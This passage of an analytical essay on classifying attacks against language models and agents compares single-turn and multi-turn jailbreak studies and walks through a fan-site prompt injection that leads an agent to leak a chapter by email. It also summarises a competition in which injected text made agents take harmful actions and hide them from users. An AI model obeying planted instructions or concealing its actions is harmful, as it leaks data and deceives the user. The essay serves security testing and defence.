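A standard record seems more promising than a standard tree of categories. Testers could agree to store the techniques, the goal, the method of generation and the access required in separate fields, and anyone could then group the results to suit their purpose. Some projects already do part of this. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) labels each test by type of harm, area of application and type of attack. Damianakis and Psounis keep the route of delivery and each dataset's original labels alongside their own. Each of their labels comes with the words that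 justify it, so that others can check it.

People would still have to agree on what counts as a story or a code, but they could wait for test results before naming the dominant technique. Testing the example means sending R to every model of interest in plain words, in the story alone, in the code alone and in both, several times each.

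## Attacks spread over several turns: Cisco's paired test of 15 models

An attacker whose coded story fails can read the refusal and keep talking. In May 2026 Cisco, which sells networking equipment and AI security products, published a comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. Some models did far worse when the attacker could continue the conversation, three did far better, and the models' ranking changed a lot. It's much less clear how much of this comes from the conversation itself and how much from the attacker's extra chances.

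### What further turns add

An attacker can often learn from a refusal what triggered it, then drop the offending word or give a better excuse. She can also avoid refusals by splitting up the task or approaching it gradually, like the reader who asked the publisher's chatbot whether the gardener was still free on the last page. A guardrail that examines each message separately is unlikely to block that question.

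Some multi-turn attacks exploit earlier turns in the conversation, whereas iterative attacks try each revised prompt in a new conversation. In an example from Purpura and colleagues, the attacker asks for an essay on the terrible health effects of Agent Orange and then for another essay taking the opposite view.

The model sees different things in the two cases. Let q be the attacker's latest message and H everything both sides wrote before it.

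Fresh conversation: reply = M(q)

Continuing conversation: reply = M(q | H)

An attacker can learn from refusals whether they continue the conversation or start a new one, but the earlier exchange can influence the model only if the conversation continues. So if language models are especially vulnerable in conversations, that influence must be part of the reason.

Cisco's researchers sort multi-turn attacks into five main strategies. Most of them have a rough single-turn counterpart in *Attack Atlas*.

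| Strategy | What the attacker does | Closest category in *Attack Atlas* |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Escalates in small steps | Embedded conversation |
| Decomposition | Asks for parts and has the model combine them | Payload splitting |
| Role play | Gives the model a persona | Role play |
| Misdirection | Keeps the purpose of the request unclear | Irrelevant distraction |
| Refusal reframing | Responds to a refusal with a new version of the request | None |

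Refusal reframing has no counterpart because it needs a real refusal to respond to.

### The same models in two tests

Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts. Their multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a company would add to a finished product.

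Single-turn ASRs ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn ASRs from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows nine of the models. (The single-turn rates for Amazon's Nova models follow from the gaps that Conley and Chang published.)

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
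| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six models, four from Anthropic and two small versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn ASRs between 12% and 17%.

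The order of the models can change greatly between the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had nearly the same single-turn ASR, about 34%, but in the multi-turn test Grok had the highest ASR of all 15 models and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest. GPT-5.4 was among the most robust models on single prompts but had the sixth-highest multi-turn ASR, about twice that of its smaller versions.

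The two Grok rows describe the same model and differ only in whether reasoning is on, meaning that the model works through a problem before it answers. The multi-turn ASR was almost 45 points lower with reasoning on. This comparison is cleaner than any between the two tests because both versions went through the same evaluation. A company that turns reasoning off to save time or money may unknowingly make the model more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

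Small differences in the multi-turn column mean little. Conley and Chang calculate 95% confidence intervals with the usual formula for a proportion p measured on n attempts:

half-width = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the 466 attacks were independent, GPT-5.4's rate would be uncertain by about 4 points either way. But attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, each conversation would count as only one observation, and the uncertainty would be almost 9 points. GPT-5.4's rise of 22 points is still far too large to be chance, but the order of the eight most robust models, whose rates all lie between 8% and 17%, is very uncertain.

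### The breakdown by strategy

Averaged over all the models, crescendo attacks succeeded 20.04% of the time and role play 29.89%, with the other three strategies in between. For each strategy, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. Conley and Chang conclude that developers should publish an attack success rate for every strategy with each new model, because an average can hide a model's weakness to one strategy.

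The large spreads are poor support for this advice. The most and least vulnerable models are 80 points apart overall, so if each model were equally vulnerable to every strategy, each strategy would still show an 80-point spread and the breakdown would add nothing. The variation within a single model from one strategy to another is more relevant.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, includes the figures needed to check this. Each model's ASR varied by only 4 to 15 points across strategies, while each strategy's ASR varied by 57 to 73 points across models. Knowing the model therefore helps a tester predict ASR much more than knowing the strategy does.

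Refusal reframing, however, was the least successful strategy against the three most vulnerable models and the most successful against three of the four most resistant ones. That would make sense if reframing helps only when a model refuses in the first place. A developer of a fairly robust model might therefore learn something from the breakdown that the average does not show.

The strategies ranked differently in the later study. Role play had the lowest average ASR of the five in 2025, counting each model equally, and the highest in 2026. The two studies tested different models and may also have used different attacks.

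In the 2026 study, an attack's goal seems to have mattered more than its strategy. Multi-turn attacks in the category "murder" succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 4% for bomb threats. These are extremes from a long list, and each is based on at most 75 attacks, so chance probably exaggerates the difference. Conley and Chang treat such figures as hints about what to test next, since most categories had only five attacks per model.

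### What was paired and what wasn't

Conley and Chang ran both tests of what they call a paired evaluation on the same models, but they used a separate set of prompts for each test and don't show that the two sets had the same goals. The highest single-turn ASRs were for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. High-scoring multi-turn categories include murder, the exploitation of forests and branded content. The researchers also deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so each model's score in a test depends partly on how hard that test's prompts were.

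The ASRs of all three Nova models were at least 26 points lower in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, which strongly suggests that more than the number of turns changed. An attacker who can send several messages can begin with the best single-turn prompt, so she should succeed at least as often on the same goals with the same judge. The multi-turn attacker must therefore have had different goals, weaker prompts or a stricter judge, or must have lost an advantage by opening gently. Whatever lowered the Nova scores may have affected other models too, so the size of the rises in ASR is also uncertain.

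Little information is available about the judge. Conley and Chang used the success labels already in their dataset without rechecking them. They treat the mix of human and automated labelling, and how well the labellers agreed, as outside the study's scope. Judging could easily differ between the tests, because a reply in a long conversation may be harmful only when combined with earlier ones.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a product that tests models for such weaknesses, used that product in the 2025 study, and recommends "professional AI security solutions" there. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but Cisco chose the prompts and supplied the labels, so an independent replication would be very valuable.

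Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 points. Because the rule considers only this difference, it would flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the best multi-turn result, but not Claude Opus 4.5, whose ASR rose fivefold. It also wouldn't flag a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests.

### Five tries instead of one

Even with identical goals and judges, a conversation gives the attacker several chances. If a single-turn attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

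1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GPT-5.4, p is 2.74%, so at least one of five independent single-turn attempts would succeed 1 − 0.9726⁵, or about 13%, of the time. The same calculation gives close matches for some of the other models.

| Model | One single-turn try | Five independent tries | Published multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 13.0% | 24.7% |
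| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 21.6% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 63.2% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 74.6% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 87.5% | 7.9% |

It's tempting to conclude that persistence explains nearly everything for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning. There are two reasons not to.

The calculation assumes that every goal is equally difficult. Suppose instead that GPT-5.4 always complies with 2.74% of the requests and never with the rest. Five attempts at each request would then still succeed only 2.74% of the time. Real models are presumably somewhere in between, so the figures for five tries are upper limits for an attacker who retries blindly. (An attacker who learns from each refusal could exceed them.)

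The other problem is that Cisco's multi-turn ASR is the share of *attacks* that succeeded, and a conversation contains 4.8 attacks on average. Conley and Chang don't report the share of conversations with at least one success. GPT-5.4's ASR works out to about 1.2 successes per conversation, so that share could be anywhere from about a quarter, if the successes are concentrated in a few conversations, to 100%.

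If an attack means one message and its reply, 24.68% is already a rate per try, so it should be compared directly with 2.74%, and the number of tries explains none of the gap. If an attack means a whole conversation, the baseline depends on how many messages the conversation contains. At 2.74% per try, the chance of at least one success would be 13% over five independent tries and 24% over ten, almost exactly the published rate.

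Conley and Chang describe an attack as an attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, which suggests that each attack contains several messages. Most categories also have five attacks per model, and there are five main strategies, so an attack may be one strategy's whole attempt at one goal. But the study doesn't give results by number of turns, so we can't properly compare one of its attacks with repeated single-turn attempts, and the close matches in the table could be coincidences.

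### Is it the conversation or the persistence?

Researchers who regard multi-turn attacks as a separate danger often cite *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The team, mostly from the data company Scale AI, had experienced red-teamers attack four defences built on a small Llama model, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. One red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each request. A second started from scratch if the first only partly succeeded, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result.

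The human red-teamers achieved ASRs above 70% against defences for which the reported ASRs of automated single-turn attacks were below 10%. On the three defences where the team ran both human and automated attacks, the humans' ASR was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined ASR of six automated attacks. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn.

This is good evidence that the defences were weaker than their published scores indicated, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Besides having several turns, the humans could use their ingenuity and send as many messages as they liked within their half-hour. They might also have done well with one message per conversation. Li and colleagues suggest testing this, and warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison.

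VentureBeat wrote that the gap in Cisco's 2025 study is "categorical, not a matter of degree", with success rates rising nearly tenfold. In the published results, the average ASR rose about fivefold, from 13.11% to 64.21%. Increases for individual models ranged from 1.7-fold to 8.5-fold, so Cisco's own summary of "2x to 10x" is also too high at both ends. Cisco also concedes in the study that an attacker could send the same prompt repeatedly until it worked.

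Chang and colleagues at Cisco attribute the differences between models largely to their developers' priorities. For example, they attribute the small rise for Google's Gemma 3 1B to an emphasis on alignment. But Gemma was also by far the smallest of the eight models, and the rise may have been small because the model was bad at following a long conversation.

*Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025), however, argues that multi-turn attacks resemble repeated single-turn ones. If so, a tester could learn much the same by running a single-turn test several times.

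#### Dialogues condensed into one prompt

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the role of conversation another way, by removing it. They took the 537 successful dialogues that Li and colleagues had collected and rewrote the attacker's side of each as a single prompt, using three fixed formats. They then compared the results with the original dialogues on four models.

| Model | Original dialogue | Each format separately | Best of the three formats |
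|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise that single prompts beat the dialogues by up to 17.5 points, but that figure compares the best of three single-prompt attempts with one attempt using the dialogue. Individual formats did between 7.8 points worse and 14.3 points better than the dialogues. On Llama, every format did worse than the dialogue, so the single prompts came out ahead only because they had three attempts.

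Still, most of the attacks worked without the conversation, so those attacks didn't need the model's earlier replies. This supports including such prompts in a single-turn taxonomy, but a single-turn attacker might not have found them, because people developed the wording by reading replies and adjusting.

The comparison also puts multi-turn attacks at a disadvantage, because Ha and colleagues replayed the old dialogues against new models as static attacks. A live attacker would have noticed when a model answered differently and changed course.

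Ha and colleagues found that irrelevant distractions worked better in a single prompt, but telling a model to continue after it had refused seemed to need the original multi-turn structure. This fits the comparison with *Attack Atlas*, where refusal reframing was the only strategy with no single-turn counterpart.

Condensing a dialogue can also make it easier to detect. Llama Guard 3 let 66.1% of the original dialogues through, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the prompts in any one format. A filter that sees the whole request at once may have an easier job. (With three formats to choose from, the attacker again came out ahead, at 71.0%.)

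#### Controlled comparisons

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the format more directly in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They found that the same content could produce different outcomes depending on whether it arrived in one message or several. Neither format was always more dangerous, and protection against one didn't guarantee protection against the other, so a multi-turn test can't replace a single-turn one.

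*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, used the same harmful goals for single-turn and multi-turn attacks and allowed one attempt at each. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often. Matching the goals removes one of the main weaknesses of Cisco's comparison, but the single-turn prompts all came from one automated generator, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. A six-turn dialogue also counts as one attempt even though it contains six messages.

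The benchmark's finding that longer dialogues work better is less convincing, because dialogues of different lengths had different goals. Another comparison covers the categories where single-turn attacks did worst. Some of those low scores will have been due to chance, so higher scores would be likely in a second test even if the extra turns had no effect.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) independently tested five published multi-turn attack methods on 159 HarmBench requests. The first test used each method's own judge and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. The results for GPT-5 changed greatly in a second test, which allowed only ten exchanges, with no starting over, and counted a success only if three judges agreed.

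| Method | Own settings and judge | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 18.3% |

Crescendo went from last place to second, and it was the strongest method on the other three models. Much of the other methods' apparent success came from lenient judges or having more chances. Foot-in-the-Door benefited mainly from a lenient judge, since its ASR as scored by its own judge fell by only about 6 points under the tighter limit.

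Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of using repeated runs. X-Teaming works through a list of different strategies, while Crescendo repeats one strategy with random changes in wording. Crescendo's ASR rose faster over the first few runs, but the two eventually reached about the same level. For these attacks, repeating one good strategy worked as well as trying a varied list, which supports the argument about persistence. It also suggests that covering every strategy in a taxonomy doesn't guarantee a stronger test.

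But persistence is only part of the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's message-writing component with those of other methods, its ASR fell considerably. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest methods, write each message in response to the previous reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues think this may explain the difference in ASR.

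Their main experiments have no single-turn attack for comparison, so they can't show whether the attacker has to read those replies within one conversation. That would take a test in which attackers have the same goals, the same judge and the same number of messages, and use them in different ways:

- sending one prompt repeatedly in fresh conversations;
- rewording the prompt after each refusal, but always in a fresh conversation;
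- rewording it within a single conversation.

If rewording a prompt works equally well with and without the earlier exchange, a single-turn taxonomy could cover most of these attacks, as long as testers allow enough attempts. If rewording works better within the same conversation, the conversation history is itself a weakness, and a test that starts a new conversation for each prompt will miss it no matter how many prompts it includes.

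## Attacks on agents: when the prompt is only one part of the attack

In Cisco's tests, the attacker always messaged the model directly. Someone can also attack an agent without messaging it, by leaving an instruction where the agent is likely to read it. Whether this does harm depends partly on the wording, but also on the agent's tools, memory and access to private data, none of which a taxonomy of prompts covers.

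### From a fan site to an outgoing email

In the fan-site example, the publisher's agent could open web pages and send email. Suppose it can also read the publisher's files. The attack might then go as follows.

1. A stranger posts a comment on a fan site, asking any AI system that reads the page to email the novel's last chapter to a certain address.
2. A reader asks the agent to summarise the site.
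3. The agent opens the page, and the application adds the page's text, including the comment, to the model's input.
4. The model fails to separate the reader's request from the stranger's and acts on both. It fetches the chapter from the publisher's files.
5. It calls the email tool with the stranger's address, and the tool sends the message.
6. The reader gets a perfectly good summary that doesn't mention the email.

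A tester using *Attack Atlas* would label the comment a direct instruction. One using IBM's later catalogue would label it an indirect instruction, which at least indicates roughly how it arrived. But the comment would get the same label in all of the following cases.

| What the agent can do | Likely result if the model obeys the comment |
|---|---|
| Read web pages | At worst, an odd summary |
| Also send email | A useless email without the chapter |
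| Also read the publisher's files | The stranger receives the chapter |
| Also keep notes between conversations | The agent may save the instruction and obey it again later |

To describe the attack fully, a tester would also have to record the entry point (a comment on a public page), the tool (email), the permissions (reading unpublished text and sending mail without approval), any change to the agent's memory, and the real-world effect (a leaked chapter).

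### Six ways in

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers on agent security and classifies attacks by how much access the attacker has during the attack. An external attacker controls only material that the agent may read or use, a user-level attacker can write in the agent's input, and an internal attacker can tamper with the model or its memory. This classification gives six attack vectors, which the survey connects to seven risks, three of which are harmful consequences.

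| Attack vector | Attacker | Leaked data | Unauthorised actions or corrupted data | Wasted resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | External | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious data | External | Yes | – | Yes |
| Tool poisoning | External | – | Yes | Yes |
| Direct prompt injection | User-level | – | Yes | Yes |
| Model poisoning | Internal | – | Yes | – |
| Memory poisoning | Internal | Yes | – | – |

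The other four risks help explain how an attack reaches those consequences. They are exposure to untrusted sources, following the wrong instructions, uncontrolled movement of data, and the model's own mistakes. In the fan-site attack, an untrusted page leads the agent to follow the wrong instruction, causing a leak. Kim and colleagues trace a real case, EchoLeak, in a similar way. An assistant retrieved a malicious document from a business email and sent private data to the attacker's server without any action by the user.

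An attack may still be possible where a cell is blank. For example, Kim and colleagues don't connect tool poisoning to leaked data, but according to MITRE's catalogue, a poisoned tool can change where another tool sends its output. Kim and colleagues also write that every vector can make an agent follow malicious instructions, although they define malicious data as material that contains no instructions. The survey is therefore a more reliable guide to the entry points than to what can follow from each.

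Kim and colleagues also rate the agent itself on seven dimensions, including the sources it reads, the sensitivity of its data, the actions it can take and how long its memory lasts. The four agents in the fan-site table differ on the last three. A company can rate an agent this way before anyone has written an attack, and will often learn more from the rating than from another list of prompts.

### Catalogues of steps

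ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, divides an attack into steps. MITRE groups techniques under tactics, which are things the attacker is trying to achieve, such as running code or keeping a foothold in the system. The fan-site attack would need at least three entries, and a careful attacker might begin with a fourth:

- finding out which tools the agent has, since the ability to send email is a way to get data out (MITRE's *Tool Definitions*);
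- placing a prompt in outside material that the model reads (MITRE's *Indirect*);
- using the agent's tools, and with them its privileges (MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*);
- sending the data out through a tool that may itself be legitimate (MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*).

If the agent saved the instruction, the tester could add an entry for poisoning its memory. That entry dates from autumn 2025. ATLAS then contained 66 techniques and 46 subtechniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Such counts soon go out of date. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with outside companies contributed more than 45 techniques and subtechniques, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

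Since 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means it worked in research, "demonstrated" means it worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker used it in a real incident. Unlike *Attack Atlas*, this gives a company some help setting priorities. But one incident is enough for the top grade, so the grade doesn't show how often an attack happens.

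The distinction is important because much of the literature on agents describes threats that nobody has tested. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) kept only 22 studies that ran a concrete attack on an agent, described it in enough detail and released material for repeating it. Its taxonomy describes a threat by four things:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the part of the system affected, B the trust boundary the attack crosses, P the security property it violates, and A the architecture researchers tested. For the fan-site attack, S might be the web browser, B the boundary between the page and the model, P confidentiality, and A a single agent with tools. The formula omits the order of events by design.

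MITRE shows the order of steps in an attack by drawing attack flows, diagrams of how one step leads to the next. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE used them to study incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous supervision. The team looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on, because defending against these should do the most good.

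*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger framework that tries to cover content as well as security. It lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The fan-site attack would come under goal hijacking (by indirect prompt injection) and data privacy violations (by exfiltration through an agent's tools). If the agent saved the instruction, the attack would also come under persistence. The framework also has entries for tampering with a tool's parameters and abusing authority delegated to an agent, so a tester can record most of what a prompt label omits.

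Twenty-five of the 112 subtechniques are kinds of harmful content, such as profanity or unauthorised legal advice, and belong in a hazard taxonomy. The framework also assigns each technique to a single objective, although Chang and colleagues say that many serve several. A company therefore can't simply add up incidents by objective.

Chang and colleagues compare their framework with ATLAS and others on seven dimensions, and theirs is the only one to get "Yes" on all seven. As with MLCommons, the taxonomy's designers also chose the criteria and did the scoring. They give ATLAS a "No" for multiple agents and tools, but MITRE had added several entries on agents two months earlier.

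OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists risks to a system, including goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that OWASP's older list for language models has no separate category for agent memory, a gap the newer list fills. The ten entries are easy to remember, but Chang and colleagues consider them too general to show how an attack works in practice.

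### What counts as one attack

Microsoft's red team uses an ontology to record each finding's system, actor, tactics and techniques, weakness and impact. A finding can have more than one entry of each type. In the fan-site attack, the actor is the stranger and the impact is the leaked chapter. The two weaknesses are that the model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data and that the email tool sends messages without anyone's approval.

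An example from Bullwinkel and colleagues' own work shows why a finding has to cover more than the prompt. The team first used injections in a language that models know less well to discover an application's internal functions. It then planted an instruction that made the application write a script to run those functions, and finally ran the script to extract private user data. A prompt taxonomy has a good label for the unusual language, but that was only the start of the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend planning tests backward, by first deciding which impacts would matter and then looking for ways to cause them.

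The schemes count different things, as the fan-site attack shows.

| Scheme | Unit | How the attack appears |
|---|---|---|
| *Attack Atlas* | A prompt | One direct instruction |
| Kim and colleagues | A way in and its risks | Indirect injection that leads to a leak |
| ATLAS | A step | At least three techniques |
| ATLAS attack flow | A chain of steps | The same techniques in order |
| Cisco | A technique under an objective | At least two techniques under two objectives |
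| OWASP's agentic list | A system risk | Goal hijacking and tool misuse |
| Microsoft | A complete finding | One actor, several steps, two weaknesses, one impact |

A report of "100 attacks tested" could mean 100 wordings of one comment or 100 different routes through a system. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tries to standardize what counts as one attack by defining an "atomic attack". It lists 284 of these and records how each enters the system, what activates it, which capability it uses, what it targets and whether it persists. It also draws 660 links between these attacks and possible safeguards.

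The chain is probably the most useful unit for a defender, because an attack fails if any necessary step does. For the fan site,

P(leak) = P(agent reads the comment) × P(model obeys it) × P(tools carry it out)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the values are 0.5, 0.1 and 1, which gives a 5% chance of a leak. If the publisher makes the reader approve every email, and readers reject nine in ten suspicious ones, the chance falls to 0.5%. The comment and the model haven't changed. Prompt categories mainly help to estimate the middle factor.

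### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan ran a large public test of this middle factor with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 models. For three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or a shopping service, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen.

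Each scenario began with an ordinary request and a conversation already in progress. The competitor could write text in one place that an attacker might plausibly control, such as a product review or a comment in a file. The agent then had one turn to respond, during which it could call several tools. To succeed, the attack usually had to both make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep the user from noticing it in the reply.

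The competitors made 271,588 different attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, an overall ASR of 3.2%. They submitted only 67,634 of these for judging, so the rate per submission was 12.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR per attempt, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, which exclude scenarios from a pilot round. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but competitors saw only anonymised model names.

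Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, since competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also turned off the providers' filters, and most of the models ran without reasoning (Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of three exceptions). But in one respect the rates are too low to be an upper bound, because they average in every competitor's failed attempts, while a real attacker can reuse an attack that already works.

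The researchers tested this by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Of these, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A red team with a limited budget might therefore learn more by collecting attacks from the hardest model to attack than by collecting a larger number from an easier one.

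All these models are now old. Only 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added for the rerun. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because 344 of the attacks were selected for having worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro again, about 37% of the rest would have worked on it too, so the improvement looks real.

An earlier competition suggests that an attack's success depends heavily on how the instruction reaches the agent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The gap was wider for prohibited actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. These rates can't be shares of all attempts, because the roughly 62,000 successes are only 3.4% of 1.8 million, so they aren't comparable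 with the 2026 figures. The two routes may also have involved tasks of different difficulty. Still, testing these agents only through the chat window would probably have made them look much safer than they were.

### Judging what the agent did

In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. An instruction hidden in another customer's review makes the assistant post a one-star review instead and tell the user that everything went as planned. A judge who reads only the reply would find nothing wrong. The judge could also make the opposite mistake and count a failed attack as a success, since an agent may claim to have sent an email when the tool call failed.

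Dziemian and colleagues therefore used two judges. A program compared the agent's tool calls, commands or clicks with the harmful action, much as AgentDojo checks its simulated accounts. A language model scored the agent's visible behaviour, mainly on whether the agent concealed the attack. Thirty-two scenarios required the attack to pass both judges, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model.

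The results show how much the choice of judge matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also satisfied the language model:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085

This is its published ASR of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the second share was only 23.7%, so an ASR of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. By the published measure, Gemini was about 17 times as vulnerable as Claude. Going by actions alone, it was about eight times as vulnerable. (These are approximations, because of the nine scenarios with only one judge.)

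Both measures are useful, but a company should look first at how often the agent takes the harmful action, and then at how often it conceals having done so. Concealment matters when the user could still undo the damage, but a stranger who has received the last chapter keeps it even if the agent tells the user what it did.

The program checks for only one expected action, so it might count an agent as having resisted even if the agent leaked the same file by another route. In a real system, testers would also have to check the final state of the files, accounts and memory.

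### How far prompt categories still help

A defender of prompt taxonomies can reply that an injected instruction is still text, so *Attack Atlas* can describe its wording whether the instruction appears in a chat window or on a fan site. Cisco's framework supports this, because it lists "instruction manipulation" and "obfuscation" under both direct and indirect injection.

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attack attempts into 27 strategies, many of them familiar from taxonomies of single-turn attacks: fiction, encoding, urgency, impersonation, emotional appeals and commands to ignore the rules. The most versatile attack was a template that presented the situation as a simulation. With only small changes in wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Attack Atlas* would classify this as virtualization, whether the agent was handling email or editing code.

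Taxonomies built for chatbots are less suited to strategies that depend on the agent's surroundings. Some competitors forged the output of a tool, wrote text in the format of a tool call or attached a harmful command to a harmless one. These strategies could be classified as nesting or distraction, but those labels wouldn't explain why they worked. The strategies with the highest attack success rates also differed across tool-use, coding and computer-use agents. Only one strategy was among the top three in more than one of these settings.

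Strategy also seems to have mattered less than the choice of model. ASRs ranged from 1.6% to 4.3% across the 27 strategies, compared with 0.5% to 8.5% across models. This probably understates the effect of strategy, because the average attempt combined four strategies, which partly cancels out the differences between them. But the roughly 44% of attempts that told the agent to act silently had an ASR of 3.0%, slightly below the average.

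Categories based on a prompt's wording don't apply when the attacker plants no instruction. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who register malicious software packages under names that language models tend to invent. A coding agent that invents such a name may then install the attacker's package while doing exactly what its user asked. A scheme based on entry points and effects can still include this attack.

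Microsoft's ontology also covers failures that ordinary users run into by accident. A prompt taxonomy can't record these failures because nobody wrote an attack.
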